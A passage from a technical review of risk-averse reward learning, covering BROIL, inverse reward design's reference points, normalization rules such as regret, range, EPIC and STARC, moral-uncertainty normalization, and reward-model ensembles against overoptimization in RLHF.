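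In the Atari game Boxing, also with three seeds and the best λ, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, and none of the five other methods scored above 1.7.

### Later work

Few later studies test BROIL or PG-BROIL directly, and none of the studies below shifts or rescales these methods' sampled rewards to see whether the policy changes.

In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) measure how uncertain each terrain's weight is, use this to choose one cautious set of weights, and plan with that set alone. They therefore don't compare returns across samples while planning. In simulation, their robot avoided dangerous terrain completely in two of three scenarios. Choosing the weights in advance reduces the computation needed for planning, but means they can't depend on which routes are available.

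*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) uses a policy gradient for CVaR much like PG-BROIL's. It samples possible environments instead of possible rewards and applies the same loss function in each, so the losses share a scale and a zero point.

Brown and colleagues had noted that sampling a posterior takes a lot of computation. Bajgar and colleagues reduce this computation by inferring the action values and then deriving the rewards from them in one step, which avoids solving the decision process again for every candidate reward. They also tested risk-averse policies and policies based on the posterior mean, and this is the closest work to an independent test of BROIL's approach.

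Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, plan for the worst reward consistent with the data, without a posterior. Their objective is regret, so offsets cancel. They restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, which limits the scale without fixing it. If the data show only that an expert behaved optimally, every scaled-down copy of a candidate reward is also a candidate. These copies don't affect a worst-case method, because shrinking a reward shrinks its regret, so the worst case is always the largest copy allowed. An average over a posterior, or over its tail, would include the smaller copies. The algorithm they implemented estimates how much better one given policy is than another, and does not search for a cautious policy.

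## What happened when inverse reward design varied the reference point?

In the appendix to their inverse reward design paper, published three years before BROIL, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points for a cautious planner. They warn there that "rewards are not absolute, they are relative".

### A written reward as evidence

A designer typically writes a reward function, watches how the robot behaves on some training maps, and revises the function until the behaviour looks right. Inverse reward design treats the final version, called the proxy, as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer has only checked the proxy on the training maps, so other reward functions that produce the same behaviour there are about as plausible.

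Rewards in this model are weighted sums of a trajectory's features. Let φ(v) be the average features that the robot produces in training when it optimizes proxy v. A designer whose true weights are w then writes proxy v with probability

exp(β w·φ(v)) / (sum over all proxies u of exp(β w·φ(u))).

The designer usually picks a proxy that leads to good behaviour, but sometimes makes a mistake. Bayes' theorem combines this formula with a prior to give a posterior over w. The formula's denominator takes a lot of computation because it requires planning with every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either estimate it from a sample of proxies or replace it with a sum over trajectories. The replacement is equivalent to solving the training map with the proxy, treating the result as if it had been demonstrated β times, and running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

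### Lavaland

The experiment uses Lavaland, a grid in which a robot should reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map also has 5% lava, which the designer forgot about. The robot never met lava in training, so any weight on lava fits the evidence equally well.

Lavaland has four versions. In the simplest, each terrain has its own feature. In another, the robot has two sensors that always agree in training, but in the test one reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. In the remaining two, each terrain produces noisy readings in 50 dimensions and nothing identifies lava. In one of these, the designer fits a linear reward to the raw readings, and in the other, the designer trains a classifier for dirt, grass and target and bases the reward on its output.

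The robot samples weights from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that it touched lava much less often than a robot that optimized the proxy reward directly. Results with raw readings were similar to those with terrain features. With the classifier, every method touched lava more often, partly because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

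This measure counts only lava, so a robot that never moved would score perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their planner also avoids good surprises, "like a giant pot of gold".

### Shifted features change the plan but not the posterior

Their Proposition 1 proves that adding the same vector φ₀ to the features of every training trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged. The shift multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β w·φ₀), which cancels. (The printed formula for the sampled version lacks an exponential in one term. Taken literally it would break this result, so it is presumably a misprint.)

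The worst-case planner scores a trajectory by the lowest value of w·φ over the sampled weights. This score has no denominator to cancel a shift in the features, so the shift can change which action the robot takes. In the appendix's two-action example, the robot takes the action whose features are all zero unless the other has a higher reward under every sample. If waiting has zero features, the robot waits even when going has the higher reward under 999 of 1,000 samples. If the features are shifted so that going has zero features instead, the robot goes unless waiting has the higher reward under every sample.

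### Inside or outside

The same thing can happen without anyone deliberately shifting the features. Suppose a robot has ten steps and can spend each one inside or outside a marked region. It has no evidence about the region, so the single weight w in its reward is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. One programmer might write a feature that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and another might do the reverse.

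If the robot spends k steps inside, its return is wk with the "inside" feature and w(10 − k) with the "outside" feature. Both versions express the same belief, that the difference in reward between a step inside and a step outside is uniform between −1 and 1. In both, every policy has an average return of zero. The table shows the CVaR at a tail mass of 5%.

| Features | Always outside | Half the time inside | Always inside |
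|---|---|---|---|
| "Inside" only | 0 | −4.75 | −9.5 |
| "Outside" only | −9.5 | −4.75 | 0 |
| Both, with independent weights | −9.5 | −7.9 | −9.5 |

The cautious robot stays out with the "inside" feature and stays in with the "outside" feature. With both features it divides its time equally, because a low weight on one side may coincide with a higher weight on the other. (The last row describes a slightly different belief, since the two weights can differ by up to 2.)

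If each step inside also earns a known reward of g, a risk-neutral robot enters when g is positive. With the "inside" feature, the cautious robot enters only if g is above 0.95, but with the "outside" feature, it enters unless g is below −0.95. For any g between −0.95 and 0.95, the cautious robot's decision therefore depends on which feature the programmer wrote.

### Three reference points

To avoid this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues subtracted a reference value c(w) from each trajectory's reward under each sample. They tried three choices of c(w). In the region example, each choice gives the same plan for the "inside" and "outside" features.

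The simplest reference point makes the starting state worth zero under every sampled reward. When the samples differ strongly, the robot tries to stay where it is, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider desirable. In the region example, the robot stays inside the region if it starts there and outside otherwise.

Another choice of reference point is the reward of the average features from training, which makes the robot default to behaving as it did in training. If it spent 30% of its training steps inside the region, it now spends three of its ten steps inside. If training had no such region, the robot stays out, and leaves if it starts inside. BROIL's baseline difference works similarly, with the demonstrator's return as the reference.

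The last choice is the logarithm of a normalizing constant:

c(w) = log of the sum over all trajectories of exp(w·φ).

Subtracting the log normalizer turns a trajectory's reward into the log probability that a noisy planner with weights w would choose that trajectory. Constant offsets in the reward then cancel in the cautious planner's score, as they do in the posterior. In the region example, if the robot can enter or leave at every step, the worst-case score is −13.1 for spending all ten steps on either side and −8.1 for spending five on each. The robot therefore spends half its time in a region it knows nothing about. This hedge makes sense if missing something good is as bad as meeting something harmful, but not if the region might be lava.

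### One worst case per trajectory or per step

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared two ways of finding the worst case. The planner can use the single sample that is worst for the whole trajectory, or it can give each state the lowest reward that any sample assigns to it. The second method produces an ordinary reward function, which a standard planner can optimize. It is also more pessimistic, because it can combine the weight on grass from one sample with the weight on lava from another. Suppose two terrains always have opposite weights, w and −w, with w anywhere between −1 and 1. One step on each adds up to 0 under every sample, but minimizing at each step can give a total of −2. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, remark that inverse reward design applies its worst case "maybe too pessimistically".

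The per-step minimum did substantially better in the comparison, and this choice made the biggest difference overall. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect the limited number of samples is the reason. Suppose there are four unknown terrains, and each sample has an independent 10% chance of giving any one of them a very negative weight. With 100 samples, each terrain almost certainly gets such a weight from at least one sample, but the chance that at least one sample gives such a weight to all four is only about 1%. If so, the per-step minimum did well because it made up for poor sampling, and its advantage might shrink with a better sampler.

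The training features did best among the reference points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the maps, since the robot could usually find a path like those in training even with lava present. They expect the right choice of reference point to be "situational".

Caution about this result is warranted because Inverse Reward Design used this small internal comparison only to choose a planner before the full experiment. The comparison covered only the version with terrain features and the one with two sensors. In both, the unfamiliar terrain was harmful, so repeating the training behaviour was right. If the designer had forgotten about gold instead of lava, the same reference point would have kept the robot away from the gold.

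### Reference points in later work

Huang and colleagues argue for using returns without a reference point. In their example, an expert takes the top route, which is worth 100 under one reward function and 70 under another. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. Huang and colleagues prefer the bottom route because it guarantees 90, while the top route could return only 70. Measuring returns relative to the expert's reverses this ranking, because the top route then always scores 0 and the bottom route scores −10 in the worst case.

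This guarantee assumes that a return of 90 is equally good under both reward functions. Adding 30 to both routes' returns under the second reward function doesn't change which route ranks higher under that function. But the top route is then worth 100 under both functions, so it has the better worst case even without a reference. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues restrict features to between 0 and 1 and weights to between −1 and 1, so the way they code the features sets the zero point.

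*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) uses inaction as the reference point. The agent maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for closing off options. For each possible reward function, the penalty measures how much an action lowers the best achievable future return compared with doing nothing for one step, ignoring any increases. Any offset appears in both returns and cancels, but reward functions with a larger scale still contribute more to the penalty.

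*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) presents a method that plans for the worst reward function among all those with a given correlation to the proxy. Every candidate must have the same mean and standard deviation under a reference policy, which fixes the offset and scale. Liu and colleagues show that the values of these two constants do not affect the best policy, and so describe fixing them as "without loss of generality". But this result only covers changing the constants for all candidates at once. A different reference policy would shift and rescale each candidate by a different amount, which could change the best policy.

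Candidate reward functions in this method can also assign arbitrarily low rewards to anything the reference policy never does, so the ideal plan avoids unfamiliar states, just as the Lavaland robot avoids lava. In simulated tasks such as traffic control, policies trained this way had better worst-case returns than those from an earlier method. However, Liu and colleagues normalized all returns using the same reference policy, so the results don't show how much the choice of reference policy matters.

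Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, built a cautious planner for 12-by-12 grids without subtracting a reference point from the rewards. One version uses the lowest reward for each state over 10 or 100 samples. Another uses the mean minus the variance, with the variance multiplied by 1 or 100. A multiplier of 1 worked best, but as with entropic risk, that result depends on the units of reward. The cautious robots tended to stay near the start, sometimes passing up routes that were both rewarding and safe enough. Liampas calls this "blindness to success" and attributes it to the simple risk measures. The zero point of the features might also have contributed, but the experiments did not vary it.

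### Asking the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be more useful than caution alone. Questions can also make the reference point matter less, since it has no effect once the samples agree on the best policy. The samples can agree even if the answers don't determine the zero point. In the region example with two features, learning which weight is larger is enough, even if their sum remains unknown.

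In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) ask the designer to choose among a few candidate reward functions. Their example is a flight-booking assistant whose designer, Alice, forgot to penalize overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly picked one in training. Inverse reward design learns only which training flight was best. The assistant therefore offers Alice two flawed reward functions, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. Her choice reveals how much she minds flying overnight. In simulations, as few as five small questions like this led to lower regret in new environments than full inverse reward design. But Mindermann and colleagues note that no question can reveal the weight of a feature missing from the training environment, such as lava.

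One way around this is to change the training environments. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the robot propose environments in which the designer's next reward function should be most informative. In a study with 14 robotics experts and a simplified driving task, this led to fewer violations, such as collisions, than using random environments or the ones that looked hardest. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let designers write a separate reward function for each environment, then combine the functions into one posterior. This took 51% less time on average than writing one function for all the environments, and led to 70% less regret in new ones.

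These studies provide little evidence about cautious planning. Mindermann and colleagues, Ratner and colleagues, and He and Dragan (in their simulations) all plan with the posterior mean, so offsets could not affect the results. Ratner and colleagues point out that this "disregards reward uncertainty".

Liampas did combine questions with caution, using a simulated designer who knew the true reward. Early on, the cautious robot's routes varied less in reward across the samples than the risk-neutral robot's, but they earned much less. This gap disappeared around when the risk-neutral robot became optimal, when the answers had almost identified the true reward. That took six questions, each answered on five maps, in the basic setup, and about eight questions when new features kept appearing.

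## Which normalizations restore invariance, and what does each cost?

A reference point cancels a sampled reward's offset. To cancel its scale as well, a planner has to divide by something. The rules in this section all have one form. For a policy with return V_i under sampled reward i, the planner computes the score

(V_i − c_i) / d_i,

with d_i positive, and then takes the mean or the CVaR of the scores. Both c_i and d_i can differ between samples, but they are the same for every policy.

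### A test for any rule

Suppose someone replaces a sampled reward with an equivalent one, so that every return V_i becomes aV_i + b, with a positive. The scores stay the same if c_i becomes ac_i + b and d_i becomes ad_i, because

(aV_i + b − ac_i − b) / (ad_i) = (V_i − c_i) / d_i.

So c_i must shift and scale with the returns, while d_i must scale with them but ignore shifts. If a rule meets both conditions, replacing a sampled reward with an equivalent one doesn't change the mean, VaR or CVaR of any policy, or which policy is chosen. Both conditions are also necessary to keep a sampled reward's scores unchanged, unless that reward gives all policies the same return.

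*MO-GRPO* (2025) proves one case of this for training a model on several reward functions at once. The method subtracts each reward function's mean over a group of outputs, divides by its standard deviation, and adds up the results. GRPO, which it modifies, adds up the raw rewards and standardizes only the total, so rescaling the separate rewards can reverse which of two outputs scores higher.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) gives a similar proof for agents whose rewards change between training stages. In that setting, every return sums over the same number of steps, so a constant added at each step gives all returns the same offset. In the Atari games, episode length depends on the policy, so such a constant changes the ranking of policies and no choice of c_i can cancel it.

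The table shows the test results for eight rules. The last two come from EPIC and STARC, distances between reward functions that were designed for comparing learned rewards with true ones, not for risk-averse planning.

| Rule | c_i | d_i | Cancels offset | Cancels scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-norm weights | 0 | length of the weight vector | no | yes |
| Baseline difference | return of a reference policy | 1 | yes | no |
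| Regret, with its sign reversed | best achievable return | 1 | yes | no |
| Log normalizer | log of the sum of exp(return) over trajectories | 1 | yes | no |
| Range | lowest achievable return | highest minus lowest return | yes | yes |
| Standard deviation | mean return of some reference policies | standard deviation of their returns | yes | yes |
| EPIC canonical form | return of an imaginary random agent | size of the canonical reward | partly | yes |
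| STARC canonical form | return of a reference policy | a norm, such as the range | yes | yes |

Unit-norm weights can do worse than the table suggests. If the features can express a constant, as the white and gray regions in TrashBot probably can, adding a constant to the reward also changes the length of the weight vector, so the reward's scale after normalization depends on its offset.

The log normalizer fails on c_i as well as d_i, because the log of a sum of exponentials doesn't scale with the returns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it loosely as a control for the total amount of reward available. If returns differ a lot between trajectories, the best trajectory dominates the sum and the score is close to minus the regret. If they differ little, the log normalizer is close to the average return over all trajectories, plus a constant. If the sampled rewards have very different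 scales, the score would therefore be something like regret under some samples and a comparison to random behaviour under others.

### Where the canonical forms put zero

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, define EPIC's canonical form using random states and actions. Let m(s) be the average reward in state s when both the action and the next state are random draws, and let M be the average of m over random states. The canonical reward for moving from s to s′ is

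R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

The two middle terms are potential-based shaping, and the last is a constant. Together, the three terms lower every policy's return over an endless episode from s₀ by m(s₀) + γM/(1 − γ), which is the return an agent would earn by acting at random and landing in a random state after every step. EPIC then compares the canonical rewards by their correlation. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) restates that this makes the distance invariant to scale, shift and shaping.

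Most of those random jumps are impossible in the real environment. Two reward functions that differ only on impossible transitions give every policy the same return, yet EPIC may assign them different values of c_i and d_i, which is why the table says "partly". The jumps are also a problem for learned rewards. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that a reward model can be inaccurate on transitions outside its training distribution.

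*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani et al., 2023) gives a canonical form that uses a real policy instead. It shapes the reward with this reference policy's value in each state and averages over the next states that can actually occur. This lowers every policy's return by the reference policy's return, so the result is exactly BROIL's baseline difference. The paper also proves that the range of returns, the highest minus the lowest, is a valid norm to divide by. A baseline difference divided by this range is therefore a STARC normalization, and it passes the whole test.

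In 49,152 comparisons between random reward functions, STARC distances with the Euclidean norm had a correlation of 0.856 with regret (the loss from optimizing the wrong reward), compared with 0.778 for EPIC. The norm mattered more than the canonical form, and one other choice of norms lowered the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052. This suggests that d_i deserves as much thought as c_i, though the experiment didn't test which norm leads to sensible caution.

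### The three policies again

Policies A, B and C return 2, 6 and 4 under one reward and 10, 3 and 7 under the other. With a tail mass of one half, changing the second reward has these effects on the policy with the highest CVaR:

| Score | No change | Subtract 6 | Multiply by 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | C | A | A |
| Return with unit-norm weights | C | A | C |
| Regret | C | C | B |
| Difference from A | A | A | A |
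| Difference from B | B | B | B |
| Range | C | C | C |
| Standard deviation over A, B and C | C | C | C |

Worst-case regret is 4 for A, 7 for B and 3 for C, so the planner picks C. Multiplying the second reward by 1/4 changes these regrets to 4, 1.75 and 2, so the planner picks B. It picks C for any factor between 2/7 and 4/3. Below 2/7 it picks B, the best policy under the first reward, and above 4/3 it picks A, the best under the second.

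Regret thus depends on scale, but more sensibly than returns do. When all returns are positive, shrinking a reward makes a cautious planner that uses returns follow that reward more closely. A planner that uses regret instead follows the reward under which the choice of policy changes the return more.

Range normalization gives A scores of 0 and 1, B scores of 1 and 0, and C scores of 0.5 and 0.57. C has the highest worst case and the highest mean (0.54, against 0.50 for A and B), and rescaling or shifting either reward doesn't change this. But without normalization, the risk-neutral choice was A. Returns vary by 7 under the second reward and by 4 under the first, and dividing by the range discards that difference.

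Baseline differences also give stable answers, but only because the baseline policy always wins here. It scores zero under both rewards, while each of the other two policies scores below zero under one of them, because the two rewards rank every pair of these policies in opposite orders. If the baseline is standing still, for example, the robot will not move. Dividing by the range doesn't change this, so a rule can be invariant and still leave the decision to whoever picked the baseline. A larger tail mass, or some weight on the average as in BROIL, makes this less extreme.

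Unit-norm weights replace an arbitrary scale for rewards with an arbitrary scale for features. Suppose the first reward puts all its weight on one feature and the second puts all its weight on another, which measures water in quarts. Switching to gallons divides the second feature's totals by 4. A weight of 4 would compensate, but the constraint keeps the weight at 1. The returns are then those in the last column, and the cautious choice changes from C to A.

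### The case for regret

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, argue for minimax regret, which chooses the policy whose largest regret over all feasible reward functions is smallest. They object that maximizing the worst-case return leads to conservative policies. A policy has regret under a given reward function only if another policy would have done better under that same function, so a reward function that gives every policy a low return has no special influence.

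Maximizing the worst-case return can work badly in their setting, where only an upper and a lower bound are known for the reward of each state-action pair. Visit counts are never negative, so every policy's worst case is the reward function that gives each pair its lower bound. A worst-case planner therefore optimizes for that single reward function and ignores the upper bounds. The worst case for regret depends on the policy, because it combines low rewards for the pairs the policy visits with high rewards for pairs it could have visited instead.

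Regan and Boutilier tested both criteria with a simulated user who answered questions such as whether a particular reward is at least 5. In 20 random decision processes with 50 unknown rewards each, minimax regret needed fewer than 100 questions on average to reach an optimal policy. The questions concerned the state-action pairs visited most often by the minimax-regret policy or by the policy against which its regret is measured. In a larger task with 900 state-action pairs, the questions covered 12% of the pairs, compared with 68% for the equivalent worst-case method.

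Minimax regret usually had a better worst-case return than even the methods that optimized for it. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to the questions, which removed more of the uncertainty that mattered, so the result is weaker evidence about which criterion is better without them. The experiment also did not test arbitrary scales, because all the bounds were in the same units.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the same criterion to a different kind of uncertainty, about which version of an environment, called a level, the agent will face. The chosen policy has the lowest expected regret under the least favourable mix of levels.

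### Policies that nobody would choose

Range and regret both depend on which other policies are available. Suppose there is also a policy D that returns −94 under the first reward and 3 under the second. D is never better than B, so no sensible planner would pick it. But adding D increases the range of the first reward from 4 to 100, which changes the scores of A, B and C under that reward to 0.96, 1 and 0.98. Only the second reward still distinguishes them much, and the range-normalized CVaR now ranks A first instead of C.

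Adding D doesn't change the regret-based choice, because D is not the best policy under either reward. But adding a policy E that returns 12 under the first reward and −50 under the second moves the choice from C to B. E raises the best return under the first reward from 6 to 12, so the worst regrets of A, B and C become 10, 7 and 8. E itself is not chosen, because its worst regret is 60.

Dependence on irrelevant alternatives is hard to avoid. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about combining several utility functions, states that a normalization must depend on them if it always leads to Pareto-optimal choices and doesn't let one utility function dictate the outcome. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option is better under one utility function without being worse under another.

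Using a fixed list of reference policies prevents D from having any effect unless someone adds it to the list. The result still depends on the list's composition. Standard-deviation normalization picks C when A, B and C are each listed once, but picks B if B is listed five times. The post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* includes indifference to cloning among its axioms for judging normalizations. Range normalization ignores copies because they don't change the highest or lowest return.

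Range normalization can work as badly with too few policies as with strange ones. Seven of the delivery robot's ten sampled rewards favour the lawn and three favour the path. If these are the only two policies, range normalization gives the better one a score of 1 and the worse one a score of 0 under each sample, so a grass penalty of 7 counts no more than a penalty of 2. At a tail mass of 20%, both routes have a CVaR of zero, and if the robot can randomize, it maximizes CVaR by choosing each route with probability one half. Without normalization, the path had the higher CVaR, 7.29 against 3.5.

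If the robot can also stay at the depot, for a return of 0 under every sample, the ranges include the value of a delivery, even though the robot would not choose to stay. The lawn then has a CVaR of 0.48 and the path 0.81, so the robot avoids the lawn again.

Philosophers face the same problem with moral uncertainty, where a person is unsure which ethical theory is right and each theory has its own units of value. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that normalizing separately within each decision can produce cyclic choices. Suppose a theory with 40% credence ranks three options Z, Y, X from best to worst, and two theories with 30% each rank them X, Z, Y and Y, X, Z. When only two options are available, any such rule reduces each theory to a vote weighted by its credence, so the person picks Y over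 X, Z over Y, and X over Z.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues address this by normalizing once, over all the decisions the person might face. Some decisions can then matter more than others under a given theory, so that telling a lie matters a great deal to a Kantian and little to a utilitarian. For a robot, this would mean computing c_i and d_i over a wide set of tasks. EPIC already does something similar, because its d_i depends on the reward function and not on which policies are available. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that their broad version is much harder to use in practice, because people often have little idea where an option falls among all possible options.

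*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) avoids using regret partly because a regret bound for one set of policies generally gives no information about another set. It instead learns the weights that stakeholders put on different outcomes and reuses them as the available policies change, since an accurate estimate of the weights still applies.

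### Rewards that barely distinguish the policies

Dividing by the range gives every sampled reward the same spread, even one whose values are almost equal. Suppose the second reward returns 7.01 for A and 7 for B and C. B is better than A by 4 under the first reward and worse by 0.01 under the second. After range normalization, B is better by 1 under the first reward and worse by 1 under the second, so the planner rates A and B equally.

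*ViRA* (2026), which covers training visual agents, discusses rewards that combine correctness with small penalties, such as one for an extra zoom into an image. GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group of attempts. If eight attempts are all correct and one used an extra zoom, that attempt gets a standardized score of −2.65 and the others get 0.38, however small the penalty. *ViRA* instead divides by one number for the whole batch. This keeps small penalties small, but the method is no longer invariant when each group has its own scale.

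Normalizing an exactly constant reward would require dividing by zero. Skalse et al. and Cotton-Barratt et al. both treat such a reward as a special case, in which it has no influence on the decision. This makes the rule discontinuous, because a reward that differs between policies by even a billionth gets full weight.

Adding a constant to the denominator reduces this problem. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking recommendations, divides by the range plus a small constant. In the near-indifferent example, a constant of 1 gives B an average score of 0.40 and A an average of 0.005. But multiplying the second reward by 1,000 raises A's average to 0.45, and A wins. The constant is in units of reward, so it brings back some of the dependence on scale that the division was meant to remove.

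### What the planner has to compute

None of these rules complicates BROIL's optimization, because c_i and d_i don't depend on the policy that the program is looking for. Brown and colleagues wrote the program for a general measure of performance, and the constraint for each sample simply becomes

z_i ≥ σ − (V_i − c_i) / d_i,

which is still linear in the visit counts.

In a process that never ends, each score is also the return under an ordinary reward function, obtained by subtracting (1 − γ)c_i from the reward at every step and dividing the result by d_i. Existing theory about uncertain rewards therefore still applies. For example, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that a worst-case planner never needs a policy that depends on more than the current state, but it also gives an example in which the best policy depends on where the agent starts. Normalization adds to this dependence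 because ranges and best returns also vary with the starting state. A robot that recomputed them halfway through a delivery might therefore switch policies even if it had learned nothing new.

Most of the computation goes into finding c_i and d_i. Regret requires solving one planning problem per sample to find the best return, and range requires solving a second to find the worst. This is feasible for 2,000 samples in a small grid. But Bayesian REX uses 9,750 sampled rewards, and training each Atari agent takes more than ten hours, so computing the ranges with two agents per sample would take over 22 years of machine time.

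Regan and Boutilier faced a harder version of the problem because their feasible rewards form a continuous set instead of a list. Their exact method worked only for small problems, but an approximation had an average error well under 10%.

Reference policies require far less computation when rewards are linear in features. The planner computes each reference policy's feature totals once, then multiplies them by each sample's weights to get the policy's return under that sample. The result depends on the choice of reference policies, but a designer can at least inspect them.

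### Should the scale go at all?

Removing offsets is easy to justify, because they don't affect which policy is better or by how much. Removing scale is harder to justify. If one plausible reward function assigns a large penalty to a mistake and another assigns a small one, a risk-averse planner arguably should give more weight to the large penalty.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend normalization with a principle of "equal say", under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence. Their example is someone with 99.9999% credence in utilitarianism and 0.0001% in a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both views assign the same value to saving a life, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions. Similarly, one sampled reward with enormous weights can determine the average of a reward posterior and, if the planner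 uses regret, the tail as well.

They also raise an objection to their own argument, that "one cannot be unfair to a theory". If little is really at stake according to a theory, an honest representation of it should reflect that. They disagree with each other about whether giving theories equal say has any bearing on how the theories actually compare.

Even people who accept equal say have to decide what to equalize. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject equalizing the range because of cases like Sophie's. She has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a theory that only divides acts into permitted and forbidden. After range normalization, a forbidden lie is as bad as the ten billion lives of agony, so she must not lie to a murderer to save her family. Policy D affects the first reward in the same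 way, because one extreme option makes every ordinary difference look negligible.

They prefer to equalize the variance and give two formal arguments for this. One measures a theory's influence by its distance from complete indifference, and the other by how much a little extra credence in the theory would improve decisions by that theory's standards. Variance is less sensitive than the range to a single extreme option, but it requires a probability distribution over options, which for a planner is again the list of reference policies.

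The samples in a reward posterior are all inferred from the same human choices, whereas moral theories share no data that could calibrate their units. If the rationality parameter β is known and the person sometimes errs, the error rate is evidence about how much the options differ in value, and dividing each sampled reward by its range discards that evidence.

In other posteriors the scale comes mostly from the prior, for example when a person's choices never conflict. If β is unknown, a sample with large rewards may just be one that treats the person as careless. Removing the scale in these cases loses little information about stakes.

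Whether to remove scale depends on where it came from. Regret suits a posterior whose offsets are arbitrary but whose scales reflect evidence. If the scales came from the prior, dividing by a range or standard deviation makes more sense, provided that few sampled rewards give all policies nearly the same value.

A compromise is to express each sampled reward in units set by two anchor policies that every sample ranks in the same order, such as delivering the parcel by the path and staying at the depot. Let c_i be the return of the worse policy and d_i the difference between the two returns. This normalization passes the test, and samples can still differ in how much grass matters relative to a delivery. The robot's ten rewards were already in such units because they all assigned the same value to reaching the door.

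One anchor must be clearly better than the other under every sample, and sometimes no such pair exists. In the A, B and C example, the two rewards rank the three policies in opposite orders, so no pair of them works. The choice of anchors can also decide the outcome. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a person torn between maximizing average and total wellbeing. If the two theories agree on the value of changes in a world with one inhabitant, the total view determines nearly every real decision, because real populations are so much larger. If they agree at a population of 10¹⁰⁰ instead, the average view does.

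## Does the same problem arise with reward models for language models?

The same problem arises in a more awkward form. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores for any prompt, so the scores for each prompt can include a different arbitrary constant.

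### One free constant per prompt

Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry likelihood depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding a number C(x) to every score for prompt x does not change the probability of any preference label.

With one reward model, these constants are harmless. RLHF usually maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref. The penalty is a weight τ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of answers have changed. The best policy is then

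π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all answers. Adding C(x) multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor.

With several reward models, the constants added to their scores can determine which answer looks cautious. Suppose five models score two answers to one prompt, and we then add −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 to the scores from models 1 to 5.

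| Answer | Scores from the five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| First, with constants | −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Second, with constants | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

After the change, both cautious rules switch from preferring the answer that the models agree about to preferring the one that the models disagree about. The variance of the constants is the same for both answers, but their covariance with the scores differs, and here it hides the disagreement about the second answer.

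Shifting all of a model's scores by one constant would not solve this. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes a standard pipeline in which developers normalize the reward model's outputs for stability. If they apply only one shift per model, a model's zero point could still be the lowest among the models for a recipe request and the highest for a coding question.

The constants matter less if the planner averages each model's scores over all prompts before looking for the worst models, because they then combine into a single offset per model, as with the sampled rewards in robot tasks. But ensemble methods for language models usually combine the scores answer by answer, so each prompt has its own set of offsets.

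### Two ensemble studies from 2023

Training against a learned reward tends to improve answers for a while and then make them worse, even as the learned reward keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent it with ensembles of five reward models. Instead of human labellers, they used a larger reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of answers for about 46,000 prompts. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

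They compared the mean score, the minimum score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. They don't describe aligning the five models' zero points or scales, so they apparently computed the minimum and the variance from raw scores.

The ensembles still helped in best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With n up to 12,500, they improved the final score from the large model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. Overoptimization occurred with the mean when labels were noisy, but not with either of the two cautious rules. When the language model was instead trained by reinforcement learning, the cautious rules needed a KL weight of only 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

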